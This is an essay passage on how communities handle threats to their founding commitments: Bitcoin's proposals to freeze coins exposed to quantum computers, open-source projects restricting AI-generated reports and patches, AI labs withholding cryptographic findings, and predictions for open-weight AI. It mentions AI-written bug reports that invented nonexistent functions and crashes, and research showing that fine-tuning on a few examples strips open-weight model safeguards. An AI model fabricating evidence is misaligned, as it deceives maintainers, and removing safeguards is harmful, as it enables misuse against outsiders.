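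The danger is greatest for coins whose public keys are already on the blockchain. Most addresses contain only a hash of the key, a fingerprint that quantum computers are not expected to reverse. But spending from an address reveals its key, which exposes any coins that remain there or arrive later. In Bitcoin's first years, many payments recorded the public key directly, including those to its missing inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. Payments to Taproot addresses, a type introduced in 2021, also record it directly. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Developers Propose Bitcoin Quantum Migration Plan That Would Freeze Legacy Coins* cites an estimate that more than a third of all bitcoins, well over six million, have exposed keys.

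### BIP-360 and BIP-361

Bitcoin's developers discuss changes in numbered documents called Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, or BIPs. BIP-360 would add a new type of address that works like a Taproot address, except that the blockchain stores only a hash of the conditions for spending the coins, and no public key. This protects coins until they are spent, but not during the minutes between when a payment reveals the key and when a block includes the payment. To protect coins during that time, Bitcoin also needs signatures that quantum computers can't forge, which the new addresses could support. Adopting BIP-360 would not break any promise, because using the new addresses would be voluntary.

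BIP-361, by Jameson Lopp and other researchers, would require owners to move their coins. Three years after activation, the network would reject new payments to the old types of address, though owners could still move coins out of them. Two years after that, it would stop accepting the old signatures, freezing every coin still protected by them. The freeze would cover many more coins than the exposed third, because a coin whose key has never appeared on the blockchain also needs an old signature to move. A possible later phase would let some owners recover their coins by proving they know the list of words from which their wallet generated its keys. Researchers haven't yet established whether this will work, and it wouldn't help owners of the earliest coins, whose wallets used no such list.

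### Confiscation or protection

Pieter Wuille, one of Bitcoin's most respected developers, said of coins vulnerable to quantum computers, "Of course they have to be confiscated." He argued that the currency could hardly keep any value if millions of coins were open to theft. Lopp preferred the word "burning", since nobody would receive the coins. His March 2025 essay, *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin* (reproduced in a mailing-list reply by Cruz, 2025), concedes that freezing coins would violate one of Bitcoin's "inviolable properties", but argues that a quantum thief would violate another, the assurance that only the holder of a key can spend the coins.

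Lopp argued that letting thieves take the coins would transfer wealth from people who had never heard of quantum computers to whoever built the first one, probably a government or a large technology company. Those who had lost their keys would be no better off, and everyone else would suffer when the new owners sold. He also thought a firm date would make procrastinators act, much as security researchers set deadlines to hurry vendors.

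His argument is persuasive if a powerful quantum computer is coming soon, but its weakness is that the freeze would happen on schedule whether or not one arrived. Someone who still had the keys but spent those five years in prison, or whose heirs found the wallet later, would be certain to lose the coins unless the recovery phase worked, whereas without a freeze they would lose them only if a thief got there first. The freeze would mainly benefit holders who had already moved their own coins and wanted to protect the price. Lopp acknowledged that neither option has the consent of the people who would lose their money.

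Saulo Fonseca replied on the mailing list that Bitcoin should offer safe addresses with no deadline and leave the rest to luck. He thought an announced freeze would do more damage than the thefts and might produce another Ethereum Classic. Agustín Cruz disagreed, arguing that mass theft would make Bitcoin look "broken, not just strict", and suggested four years' notice. Hunter Beast, an author of BIP-360, opposed confiscation and expected the market to absorb the old coins over time.

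Two other proposals try to avoid the choice. Hourglass, which Beast helped write, would let people keep spending the earliest type of coin but limit the total to one bitcoin per block. There are about 1.7 million of these bitcoins, and the network adds roughly 52,600 blocks a year, so thieves would need more than 30 years to take them all. Honest owners would face the same limit. BitMEX Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, has suggested a "canary", a sum of bitcoin at an address for which nobody has the private key. The freeze would begin only if someone spent this bitcoin, which would require a quantum computer. This answers the objection that a freeze might prove unnecessary, but a thief could ignore the canary and take other coins first.

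### Where the plans stood in December 2026

On 3 December, nine senior developers of Bitcoin Core, the network's main software, named quantum-resistant signatures their top priority and promised a full draft by the end of January 2027, according to Crypto Briefing's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* (2026). They gave no date for activation. Five days later, *Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade as industry giants pledge support* (Shen, 2026) described a design built around SHRINCS, a signature scheme that relies only on hashes. A SHRINCS signature is at least 324 bytes, about five times the size of Bitcoin's newest signatures, so fewer payments would fit in each block.

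The design also offers P-521, a larger version of the elliptic-curve cryptography Bitcoin already uses. It would only postpone the problem, because Shor's algorithm works on it too, but it should be easier for companies to adopt. Large custodians such as Coinbase often split a key between several computers that sign together, so that no single break-in can empty a wallet. In *Coinbase's Bitcoin Post-Quantum Requirements*, Ivezic (2026) considers this split signing the hardest of Coinbase's demands to meet with post-quantum signatures.

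The freeze has made much less progress. BIP-361 was still a draft when Bitcoin Magazine described it, and Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is among the largest holders of bitcoin, has rejected freezing coins (Prior (2026), in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*). Bitcoin has no formal vote that could overrule him. Its rules change when enough miners, companies and users run new software, and anyone who refused the freeze could try to fork the network.

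Developers can put the decision off for now, since owners need safe addresses before anyone can require them to move their coins. But delay leaves exposed coins at risk for longer. If BIP-361 took effect at the start of 2028, the old signatures would remain valid until 2033, and a thief with a quantum computer could take exposed coins before then.

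## Open-source projects face AI-found flaws and AI-written submissions, 2025 to 2026

Open-source maintainers had much less warning about language models than Bitcoin's developers have had about quantum computers. By 2025, the models could write a plausible bug report or patch in seconds. Some maintainers stopped paying for reports or limited how many changes a person could submit, while others refused outside code altogether. The company Cal.com stopped publishing its product's code. By December 2026, the debate had spread to cryptography, where two AI companies were withholding flaws that their models had helped to find.

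### The cost of checking

Outsiders propose changes to a project on GitHub by opening a pull request, and the effort of preparing one used to filter out most people who weren't serious. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, the company's director of open-source programmes, argues that AI has made submissions easier to create but no easier to review. She also concedes that the old barrier kept people out.

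The problem is clearest in security reports. Suppose a maintainer needs three hours to check each report and 15% of reports describe a real flaw. The project then spends 20 hours for each flaw it confirms, or 60 hours if the share falls to 5%. The people sending the reports spend none of this time. Someone who writes a report in a minute can send dozens and hope that one earns a reward, while someone who has worked on a report for two days will want to be fairly sure of it.

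Three hours is probably a low estimate for curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In September 2025 the project received three or four reports a week. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually occupied several of the security team's seven members, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

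### curl stops paying for reports

curl had offered rewards since 2019, and by January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports had once been valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg later showed an audience one of the bad ones in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The function it complained about did not exist, and its author, or more likely a model, had invented the crash and the debugging session that supposedly proved it.

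Stenberg announced in January that the rewards would stop at the end of the month. The project also left HackerOne, a commercial platform for security reports, and began taking reports on GitHub. He admitted in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) that the move was a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards.

The invented reports largely disappeared that spring. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts, about 15 or 16% of reports were valid again by April, although the volume had doubled. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for most of the improvement than the end of the rewards, because people from dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, described the same trend when Stenberg polled maintainers. Ending the rewards may still have discouraged some of the worst submitters.

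### Accurate reports and a public queue

Better reports increased the workload because a maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to investigate a plausible one. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that he spent almost all his time on them and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. At three hours each, 70 reports a week would occupy five people full time. A year earlier, one person could have handled a week's reports in little more than a day.

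Some people who dislike AI advised Stenberg to ignore anything a model had helped to write. He answered in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that the reports were typically correct, and that leaving real flaws unfixed because of who or what had found them would betray curl's users.

Instead, since 26 October 2026, the curl team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its open GitHub page, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that more than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below the "high" level. Stenberg described the change as a matter of survival and hoped that outsiders would help assess reports and write the public warnings.

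This is close to the full disclosure that Bugtraq's founders wanted in 1993, at least for minor flaws. It also follows the reasoning behind Project Zero's shorter deadlines, which is that several people are now likely to find the same flaw. The team may underrate a flaw, or an attacker may combine several minor ones before the next release. Researchers who are unsure how severe a flaw is can still report it privately, which should catch some of these cases.

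By 14 November people had submitted more than 50 reports in public, and 18 confirmed flaws were awaiting the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. The project had also asked Anthropic to scan its code, and received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team had confirmed five and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, which are still useful to fix. The result suggests that AI still struggles to tell which bugs are dangerous, and that making this judgement takes up most of the maintainers' time.

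### Deciding who may submit

Other projects restricted code submissions. Ghostty, a terminal program by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, first asked contributors to disclose their use of AI in August 2025. In January 2026 it limited AI-assisted pull requests to problems the maintainers had already agreed to fix. Hashimoto uses AI himself but objected to people submitting code they didn't understand.

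In February he released Vouch, a tool that lets a project require newcomers to get a trusted person's approval before contributing. The project keeps a list of approved people and can also block people by "denouncing" them. Projects can use each other's lists, so approval in one project can help a newcomer contribute to another.

Vouch resembles PGP's web of trust, but its users vouch for a person's conduct, which is much harder to check than the key ownership that PGP's users vouched for. Shared lists could also spread a mistaken or spiteful denunciation to projects that know nothing about the dispute. The system should work well against careless strangers, who won't bother to find a sponsor, but poorly against someone as patient as xz's Jia Tan.

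On 13 February, GitHub gave every project a simpler tool by letting maintainers turn off pull requests, as they already could with bug trackers and wikis, or accept them only from people with permission to change the code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and a way to stop outsiders from opening issues, the entries in which people report bugs or request features, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026). curl's maintainers now allow two open pull requests per contributor, whether or not the person uses AI (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

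All of GitHub's controls are optional, and Wolf acknowledged that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors. GitHub has mixed interests because it also sells Copilot, one of the tools people use to generate pull requests.

### tldraw and Ladybird refuse outside code

tldraw, a drawing library for websites, had already closed its doors. Its code is public, though its licence restricts commercial use. In January 2026 its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced that the project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Many of these looked fine at first but came from people who had never studied the code and didn't answer questions about it. Ruiz accepted part of the blame. He had been using an AI script to expand his rough notes into bug reports, some of which were wrong, and outsiders' AI tools had then written fixes for problems that didn't exist.

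More fundamentally, Ruiz argued that if AI makes writing code easy, a maintainer who knows the project can generate the code and check it, so a stranger's version saves little work. Strangers can still offer information, such as a clear account of a bug. He called the closure temporary, until GitHub provided better tools for managing contributions. The main tool GitHub delivered a month later was a setting that let projects impose the same kind of closure.

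Ladybird, a web browser that has not yet had its first alpha release, went further on 5 June and restricted code submissions to its maintainers. Its founder, Andreas Kling, said in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026) that the project would close all open pull requests and would not accept patches by email or any other route. Outsiders can still report bugs, test websites and join design discussions.

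Kling's reasons were partly about security. A browser runs code from any website a user visits, so one disguised flaw could be enough for an attacker. Maintainers used to learn whom to trust from people's contributions, because a large patch took effort, which was "a reasonable proxy for good faith". AI has made that evidence easy to fake. An attacker repeating the xz operation would no longer need two years of honest-looking work, or could do that work for many projects at once.

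This argument is stronger than the complaint about low-quality code because it applies even when every patch is good. But the old system also trained maintainers, and Kling noted that many of Ladybird's own developers had started by sending patches to projects they cared about. Ladybird employs developers and can hire more, but a volunteer project with the same rule would have trouble replacing maintainers who quit and could end up depending on one person, as xz did.

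Ladybird gave up the custom of letting anyone contribute to the official version, but it remains open source, since the Open Source Definition doesn't require a project to accept outside changes. SQLite, a database that runs on nearly every phone, has worked this way for many years.

The stated reason for a restriction also affects how long it is likely to last. The maintainers of curl, Ghostty and tldraw were short of time, so more paid reviewers or better filtering could let them relax their rules. Ladybird's security problem will remain even when its maintainers are less busy. In all four projects, the founder or a small team decided without a general vote.

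### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, published its code for five years. In April 2026 it stopped publishing the version that runs its own service. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. He compared publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", and argued that finding a way into an application once took a skilled attacker a lot of time, whereas AI can search an entire codebase systematically.

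His most persuasive point was that each AI scanner finds different flaws, so the company can't tell when it has found them all. curl's experience supports this, since AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes there in less than a year. Later scans still found more flaws, and an attacker needs only one that every earlier scan missed.

Secrecy also works better for Cal.com than it would for curl. People can analyze a program they have downloaded even without its source code, but they can't download software that runs only on a company's servers.

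Critics replied that defenders can use the same tools and run them on new code before publishing it. A company that runs its own service can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while curl's users have to install an update. Open projects can also get free help, such as the Anthropic service for critical open-source projects that scanned curl. These replies weaken Pumfleet's case but don't fully answer it, because defenders still have to find nearly every flaw.

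Others suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors and customers from using its work for free. They pointed to Cal.diy, the edition with public code that Cal.com still offers to hobbyists. Pumfleet acknowledged that the production code had already "significantly diverged" from it before the announcement, with major rewrites of how the system handles logins and data.

Outsiders can't determine the company's motive. A company worried about security would also rewrite its login system. Cal.diy's licence is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Cal.com's old licence, the AGPL, required anyone who offered a modified version as an online service to share their changes, while Cal.diy's MIT licence lets a competitor keep its changes secret. But the company gives up less by allowing this if the most valuable code is missing from Cal.diy.

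Attackers can search Cal.diy for flaws that the commercial product shares, so the product is safer the more the two differ. But greater differences also mean that customers can learn less from Cal.diy about the software that holds their data.

Pumfleet hoped to return to open source one day, but he didn't say what would have to change first. Wikipedia's "experiment" with article creation had no criteria for success either, and it became permanent. Two months after Cal.com's move, Ladybird stopped accepting outside patches but kept its own code public, although it had at least as much to fear from attackers as Cal.com did.

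### The restricted findings in cryptography

Cryptographers have an even stronger tradition of openness. They publish their designs and invite attacks, because people have little reason to trust a cipher that nobody has tried to break. But vendors can't patch a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the method has to switch to another one, which can take years.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The price of bitcoin fell sharply. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to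 the public. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement didn't mention a pause in research. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026) also reported the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but was unsure whether every company had complied.

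Reuters's sources also said the NSA was considering lasting rules, under which AI industry researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and the agency might see any significant discovery first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If so, they would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government investigated Zimmermann over the export of PGP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

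Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported careful disclosure, especially when people need time to protect systems already in use, but distinguished delaying a discovery's publication from delaying the discovery itself. She argued that a pause might only give other countries time to find the same weaknesses first, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She disclosed in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

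The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A spy could steal a result that a company keeps unpublished, but not one it hasn't produced yet. This could justify a short pause while the companies improve their security. It's a weaker reason for permanent controls, since other countries can train their own models, and a first look would give the NSA advance notice of flaws it might prefer to exploit.

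The joint statement approvingly cited Goldwasser's warning about slowing research, which is hard to reconcile with the reported pause. The companies' treatment of publication is closer to what she recommends. On 30 November Anthropic had published an attack on some lattice-based schemes, a family that includes leading post-quantum methods. According to Goldwasser, the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten today's systems. Anthropic held back findings about cryptography that people rely on now.

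Unlike the researchers who accepted 45- or 90-day deadlines, the companies have set no date for releasing the details. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will take longer, and the companies could cite any of them as a reason to keep waiting.

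## Which changes members accepted, and what that predicts for open-weight AI

Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their cryptographic findings without asking anyone. Leaders of open communities usually have less freedom because members can protest, leave or fork the project. Even so, the general membership voted in only four of the fifteen cases below, and only three cases produced a rival network, mailing list or family of programs.

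| Case and commitment | Pressure | Who decided | Procedure | Could it be undone? | What members did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2005–2018: anyone may create an article | Both attack and misuse | Founder, then editors | Order; later a trial and a vote | Yes, with broad agreement | Stayed, and voted for a stricter rule |
| PGP, 1997: no back doors | Business demand; police pressure in the background | PGP Inc. | Company decision | Yes | Protested; developers built programs without the feature |
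| Security researchers, from 2000: publish flaws | Both | Researchers and their employers | Each set a deadline | Yes | Mostly adopted deadlines; some started a rival list |
| PyPI, 2022–2024: anyone may publish | Attack | Administrators | Announcements and a staged rollout | Yes | Complied; a minority protested |
| Linux, 2024: judge people by their code | Sanctions law | Senior developers | Edit with little explanation | Yes, with documents | Protested; no significant fork |
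| Tor relays, 2014–2026: anyone may run one | Attack | Directory authorities | Majority vote, with some reasons secret | Yes | Complained; relay numbers held up |
| Tor onion services, from 2007: nobody can censor a site | Misuse | Developers | Design choice | Commitment kept | Stayed; outsiders objected |
| Ethereum, 2016: nobody can interfere with a contract | Attack | Developers and miners | Improvised, with a hasty vote | No | Most upgraded; a minority kept the old ledger |
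| Ethereum, 2018: the same | Accident | Ether holders and developers | Week-long vote | Commitment kept | Accepted the refusal |
| PGP keyservers, 2019–2021: never delete records | Attack, then privacy law | Programmers and one pool operator | New defaults; closure | Partly | Moved to new servers; many operators left |
| Ethereum, 2022: anyone may use the network | Misuse, then sanctions law | Individual validators | Each chose alone | Commitment kept | Built alternatives to filtering |
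| Arbitrum, 2026: only the key's holder can move money | Attack, mostly on another project's users | Elected council, then token holders | Emergency power, then votes | Partly | Many approved; critics feared later freezes |
| Bitcoin, since 2025: nobody freezes coins | Expected attack | Nobody yet | Open debate | No | Still disagree |
| curl, 2026: pay for reports and fix flaws in private | Overload | Founder and a small team | Announcement | Yes | Kept sending reports |
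| Cal.com, 2026: the code is public | Feared attack | Company | Announcement | Yes | Critics doubted the motive |

With so few cases, statistics are of little use. A better test of any explanation is to find the case that supports it best and the one that fits it worst.

### Whom the change protected

Tor provides the clearest evidence that members compromise more on their principles when they are the ones under attack. The project removed hundreds of relays to protect its users but refused to block websites to protect abused children. The same people held the same principles in both cases, so it probably mattered who was being hurt.

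An attack on a community seems to make its members willing to consider a change without making them agree on it. The victims of the DAO theft were members of the Ethereum community, yet the rescue split it. Bitcoin's holders are also the ones at risk from quantum computers, and they can't agree on whether to freeze vulnerable coins.

When communities restricted something mainly to protect outsiders from misuse, a government was usually pressing them to do it, as with the validators who filtered Tornado Cash transactions. The main exception is deadlines for publishing security flaws, though these also benefited researchers.

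### Narrow exceptions

PyPI's login rule met little resistance because it required little of maintainers. The DAO fork was also a narrow change, but it caused the worst split in the table. Some people had joined because nobody could interfere with a contract, and even one interference removed their reason for joining.

Narrow interventions seem to be about as effective as broad ones. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 thefts and other failures on blockchains and checked 52 emergency interventions by hand. Freezing particular accounts or features contained 43.5% of the damage on average, compared with 40.4% for halting a whole application or network. It was also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. Narrow freezes can still fail to stop a theft. In November 2025 the blockchain Sonic froze a thief's address,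 but 78.5% of the money escaped because the thief had signed approvals that let another address move it.

Time limits on emergency powers can also keep a team from stopping a theft. Balancer, an exchange, had designed its power to pause trading so that it would expire. When thieves struck, the team could pause the newer pools of money but not the older ones, whose time limit had passed. By contrast, StakeWise, another project affected by the theft, used its emergency power to recover $20.7 million and then started a vote on giving that power up.

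### Powers agreed in advance

Arbitrum's council acted under a written constitution and met far less resistance than the developers who improvised the DAO rescue. The strongest counterexample is Wikipedia in 2005, where Jimmy Wales followed no agreed procedure, yet his order has lasted for years. Agreeing on powers in advance can also draw objections. Arbitrum's critics disliked the freeze partly because the council would keep that power afterwards.

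Elem and Talmon put this trade-off into a formula:

expected cost = standing cost of the power + chance of a theft × (response time × loss per minute + disruption)

The standing cost is the trust a network loses just because somebody could intervene. In the 52 checked cases, small groups of key holders typically took about 30 minutes to contain a theft, and councils took 60 to 90. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a theft that drains $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $3 million if key holders contain it in 30 minutes and $7.5 million if a council contains it in 75. If both cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice only when its standing cost is at least $4.5 million lower.

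Elem and Talmon scored the mood of 271 forum and Twitter posts with a program that relies on a list of positive and negative words. The average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1. They read this as a tendency to accept interventions, but a score that close to zero shows almost no tendency either way. A word list also can't reliably distinguish anger at the thief from anger at the council.

*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a careful specification for another blockchain, still lists the hardest questions as open: how to limit an emergency committee's powers and how members should review its actions after a crisis.

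### Votes and conflicts of interest

Wikipedia's 2018 vote, held after a six-month trial, is the best evidence for letting members decide. PyPI is the strongest evidence that a vote isn't necessary, since its administrators explained their rule at length but never held one. Ethereum's 2016 vote did not prevent the community from splitting.

Elem and Talmon report a success rate of 87.8% for interventions that a community authorised, compared with 54.4% for councils and 38.0% for key holders. This is weak evidence for voting, because the 87.8% comes from five cases, and in at least two of them somebody had frozen the money before the community decided. The score also measures only recovered money, so the DAO fork counts as a 100% success even though some members left.

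Conflicts of interest have not reliably led members to reject a change. Ether holders refused to rescue Parity's well-connected owners in 2018, but in 2016 most of the network followed developers with ties to The DAO. A personal stake can even help win support. Daniel Stenberg had a strong interest in reducing curl's workload, and the people who depended on curl could see that his exhaustion affected them too.

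### The cost of leaving

If members can leave easily, leaders are likely to be more careful, and those who stay are likely to agree with the changes. Ethereum fits the second prediction well, since dissenters could keep their coins on the old ledger.

Redis, a widely used database, is a counterexample to the first half, because its owner changed the licence despite a credible threat that contributors would leave. In 2018 the company promised to keep the project's open-source licence permanently, but it broke that promise in March 2024 to stop cloud companies from profiting from its work. According to *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, twelve regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the changes in the year before the switch, and none of them contributed regularly in the six months after. Many moved to a fork called Valkey, where 18 of the 29 regular contributors had worked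 on Redis.

Similar licence changes at Elasticsearch, a search engine, and Terraform, a tool for managing servers, barely affected who wrote the code. Company employees had written more than 90% of it all along, so the lack of change isn't evidence of consent. People who wanted a free Terraform still started a fork, although none of the fork's developers had contributed to the original. All three changes were responses to commercial pressure, not security threats, but they show that counting departures can measure consent only when outsiders wrote much of the code.

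Security crises seldom drive developers away in large numbers. In *Resilience in Free/Libre/Open Source Software*, Hale (2021) studied 28,775 Debian packages, 944 of which had had a security warning. Packages are normally updated less often as they age, but this slowdown was about 27% weaker after a warning. Some of the extra updates may have been security fixes, and the study didn't look at rule changes.

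Totals can also hide important losses. Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, examined 464 open-source security projects and found that 36 people, about a third of one percent of contributors, did half the work that crossed from one group of projects to another. If ten of them quit over a new rule, the total number of contributors would barely change.

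None of these explanations covers every case, but a combination fits best. Members tended to accept a change when it placed little burden on most of them and left them free to carry on much as before. The DAO fork and Bitcoin's proposed freeze do not meet these conditions for the members who care most about permanence, because neither could easily be reversed.

### Ostrom's design principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked a related question about fisheries, forests and pastures, some of which local people had managed for centuries without ruining them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists the eight principles she found in the successful ones:

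- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for the people they affect
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that grow with the seriousness of the offence
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities who respect the group's right to govern itself
- several layers of organisation in large systems

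Researchers have applied the principles to Wikipedia and to Drupal, a tool for building websites, but have done little to test them on open-source software in general, according to *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022).

The principles work well for maintainers' attention, which runs out, but are harder to apply to software itself, because copying a program doesn't use it up the way catching a fish does. Limits on open pull requests set a boundary, and Ghostty's system of vouching and denouncing provides monitors and penalties. Tor has monitors and several layers of organisation, but it handles disputes badly because it can't tell operators why it removed their relays. The old keyservers lacked outside recognition, because privacy law made no allowance for a directory that nobody could edit.

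PyPI doesn't fit the theory, because its maintainers had no such say in the rules. Perhaps having a say matters less when a rule is easy to follow, whereas a bad rule could have left Ostrom's fishermen without a living.

The principles describe lasting institutions, not emergencies, so they are more useful for judging what later happens to an exception. A temporary rule with no end date is likely to stay, since the projects Noori and colleagues studied added 82,076 lines to their governance files and deleted only 25,793.

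### Five predictions for open-weight AI

These predictions follow from the older cases, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. Hosts, the websites from which people download models, will secure their own platforms sooner than they limit what users do with models. A large host that banned a whole class of capable models before adopting basic protections, such as scanning uploads for malware, would refute this. It is the safest of the five.

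2. Developers will accept delays more readily than permanent limits. If a developer holds a model back for safety reasons and names a date or a test for releasing it, the full weights will usually come out within a year. If it names neither, they usually won't. Similar release rates in both groups would refute the prediction.

3. Limits that mainly protect outsiders will follow a law, a government request or a threat to somebody's business. One volunteer project that adopted a binding limit on use without such pressure would count against this, and several would refute it.

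4. New limits will apply to future models, while the older ones stay in use. The prediction fails if most users give up a less restricted model because its developer withdrew it, when they could still get a copy and had nothing better to switch to.

5. Users who object to a developer's new rules will mostly switch to a competitor's model. They won't take over the old one and keep training it at a comparable scale. A group of outsiders that kept such a fork competitive for a year would refute this. It is the shakiest prediction, since the people who forked Terraform also started without experience of the code.

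### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a developer can't recall released weights or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, make users install updates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered people and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

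People were releasing software and exploits they couldn't recall long before open-weight models. Nobody could recall PGP after June 1991 or a published exploit after it reached Bugtraq, and vulnerable copies of Log4j will be around for years. The comparison with PGP holds up well, but the one with Log4j doesn't. A company that installs a security patch protects itself, whereas a model's safeguards protect other people from its user, so a criminal has good reason to remove them.

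Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed the effects of leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. Modifying the largest models still requires expertise and expensive hardware, but one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

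A better defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and made the model much harder to adapt for harmful uses. Another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering may also do little to prevent hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

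The objection therefore weakens any prediction that relies on repairs or emergency powers after release, because no council can freeze a model on someone's own computer. It also strengthens the case for staged release, since the last chance to control a model comes before its weights are public, although hosts can still remove it from their own sites afterward.

### Companies and their users

In most of the communities in the table, members built the thing they were arguing about, which is often not true of open-weight AI. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects. In the company-led projects, such as Meta's Llama, staff made the decisions and outsiders could only send requests. Even BigScience, which brought together more than 1,000 volunteers to build the BLOOM model, left the final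 say with an executive at the company Hugging Face. Earlier research cited in the paper found that users gather around a new model and soon move on to the next, so few stay long enough to form a community with a shared promise.

The best reply comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which found that industry's share of open-model development had fallen from 70% before 2022 to 37%, while unaffiliated developers' share had risen from 17% to 39%. Much of what these developers do is probably adapting models that companies trained. That work matters because many people run the adapted versions, but it gives the developers little control over whether a company releases its next model.

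The right comparison for open-weight AI is therefore Redis, Elasticsearch and PGP Inc., not Debian or Wikipedia. This is why the fifth prediction is for switching instead of forks. It also means a developer can abandon openness without persuading anyone, as Cal.com did.

### Harm to people outside

Most victims of misuse are not members. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Members' acceptance of a change can help predict what developers will do, but it can't show that the members were right.

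Advocates of PGP and Tor answered the same objection by pointing to outsiders who benefit, and open AI models also benefit outsiders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, while others could concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. Security defenders can also run open models on their own machines to look for flaws. These benefits are real, but they mostly go to different people from those who are harmed, so adding them up isn't enough.

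Developers also argue that a release does little harm if criminals can already get something just as good. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for models well behind the leading ones, but warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each one looks acceptable by itself. The first release makes the next one easier to defend, because any developer can make this argument once a rival has published a comparable model.

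## Open-weight AI communities and their first restrictions, 2022 to 2025

Open-weight AI had its own disputes before 2026, and they offer an early check on these predictions. Developers wrote bans on harmful uses into licences, hosts blocked models, and a volunteer group withdrew a dataset that many image models depended on. By 2025 some developers were also trying to make models safer before release, because they could do little afterwards.

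### What each group promised

EleutherAI began in 2020, when volunteers on the chat platform Discord set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through its own service. In 2021 they published their model GPT-J under an open-source licence that let anyone use it for any purpose. LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, publishes datasets for training image models and describes its work as "100% free".

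Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing models. Its stated mission is "to democratize good machine learning", and the word "good" gives it some grounds for refusing a model. Users of image models had no charter, but they gathered around programs they could run at home without anyone's approval. Company labs made the weakest promises. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, and a year later wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

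### Licences that forbid uses

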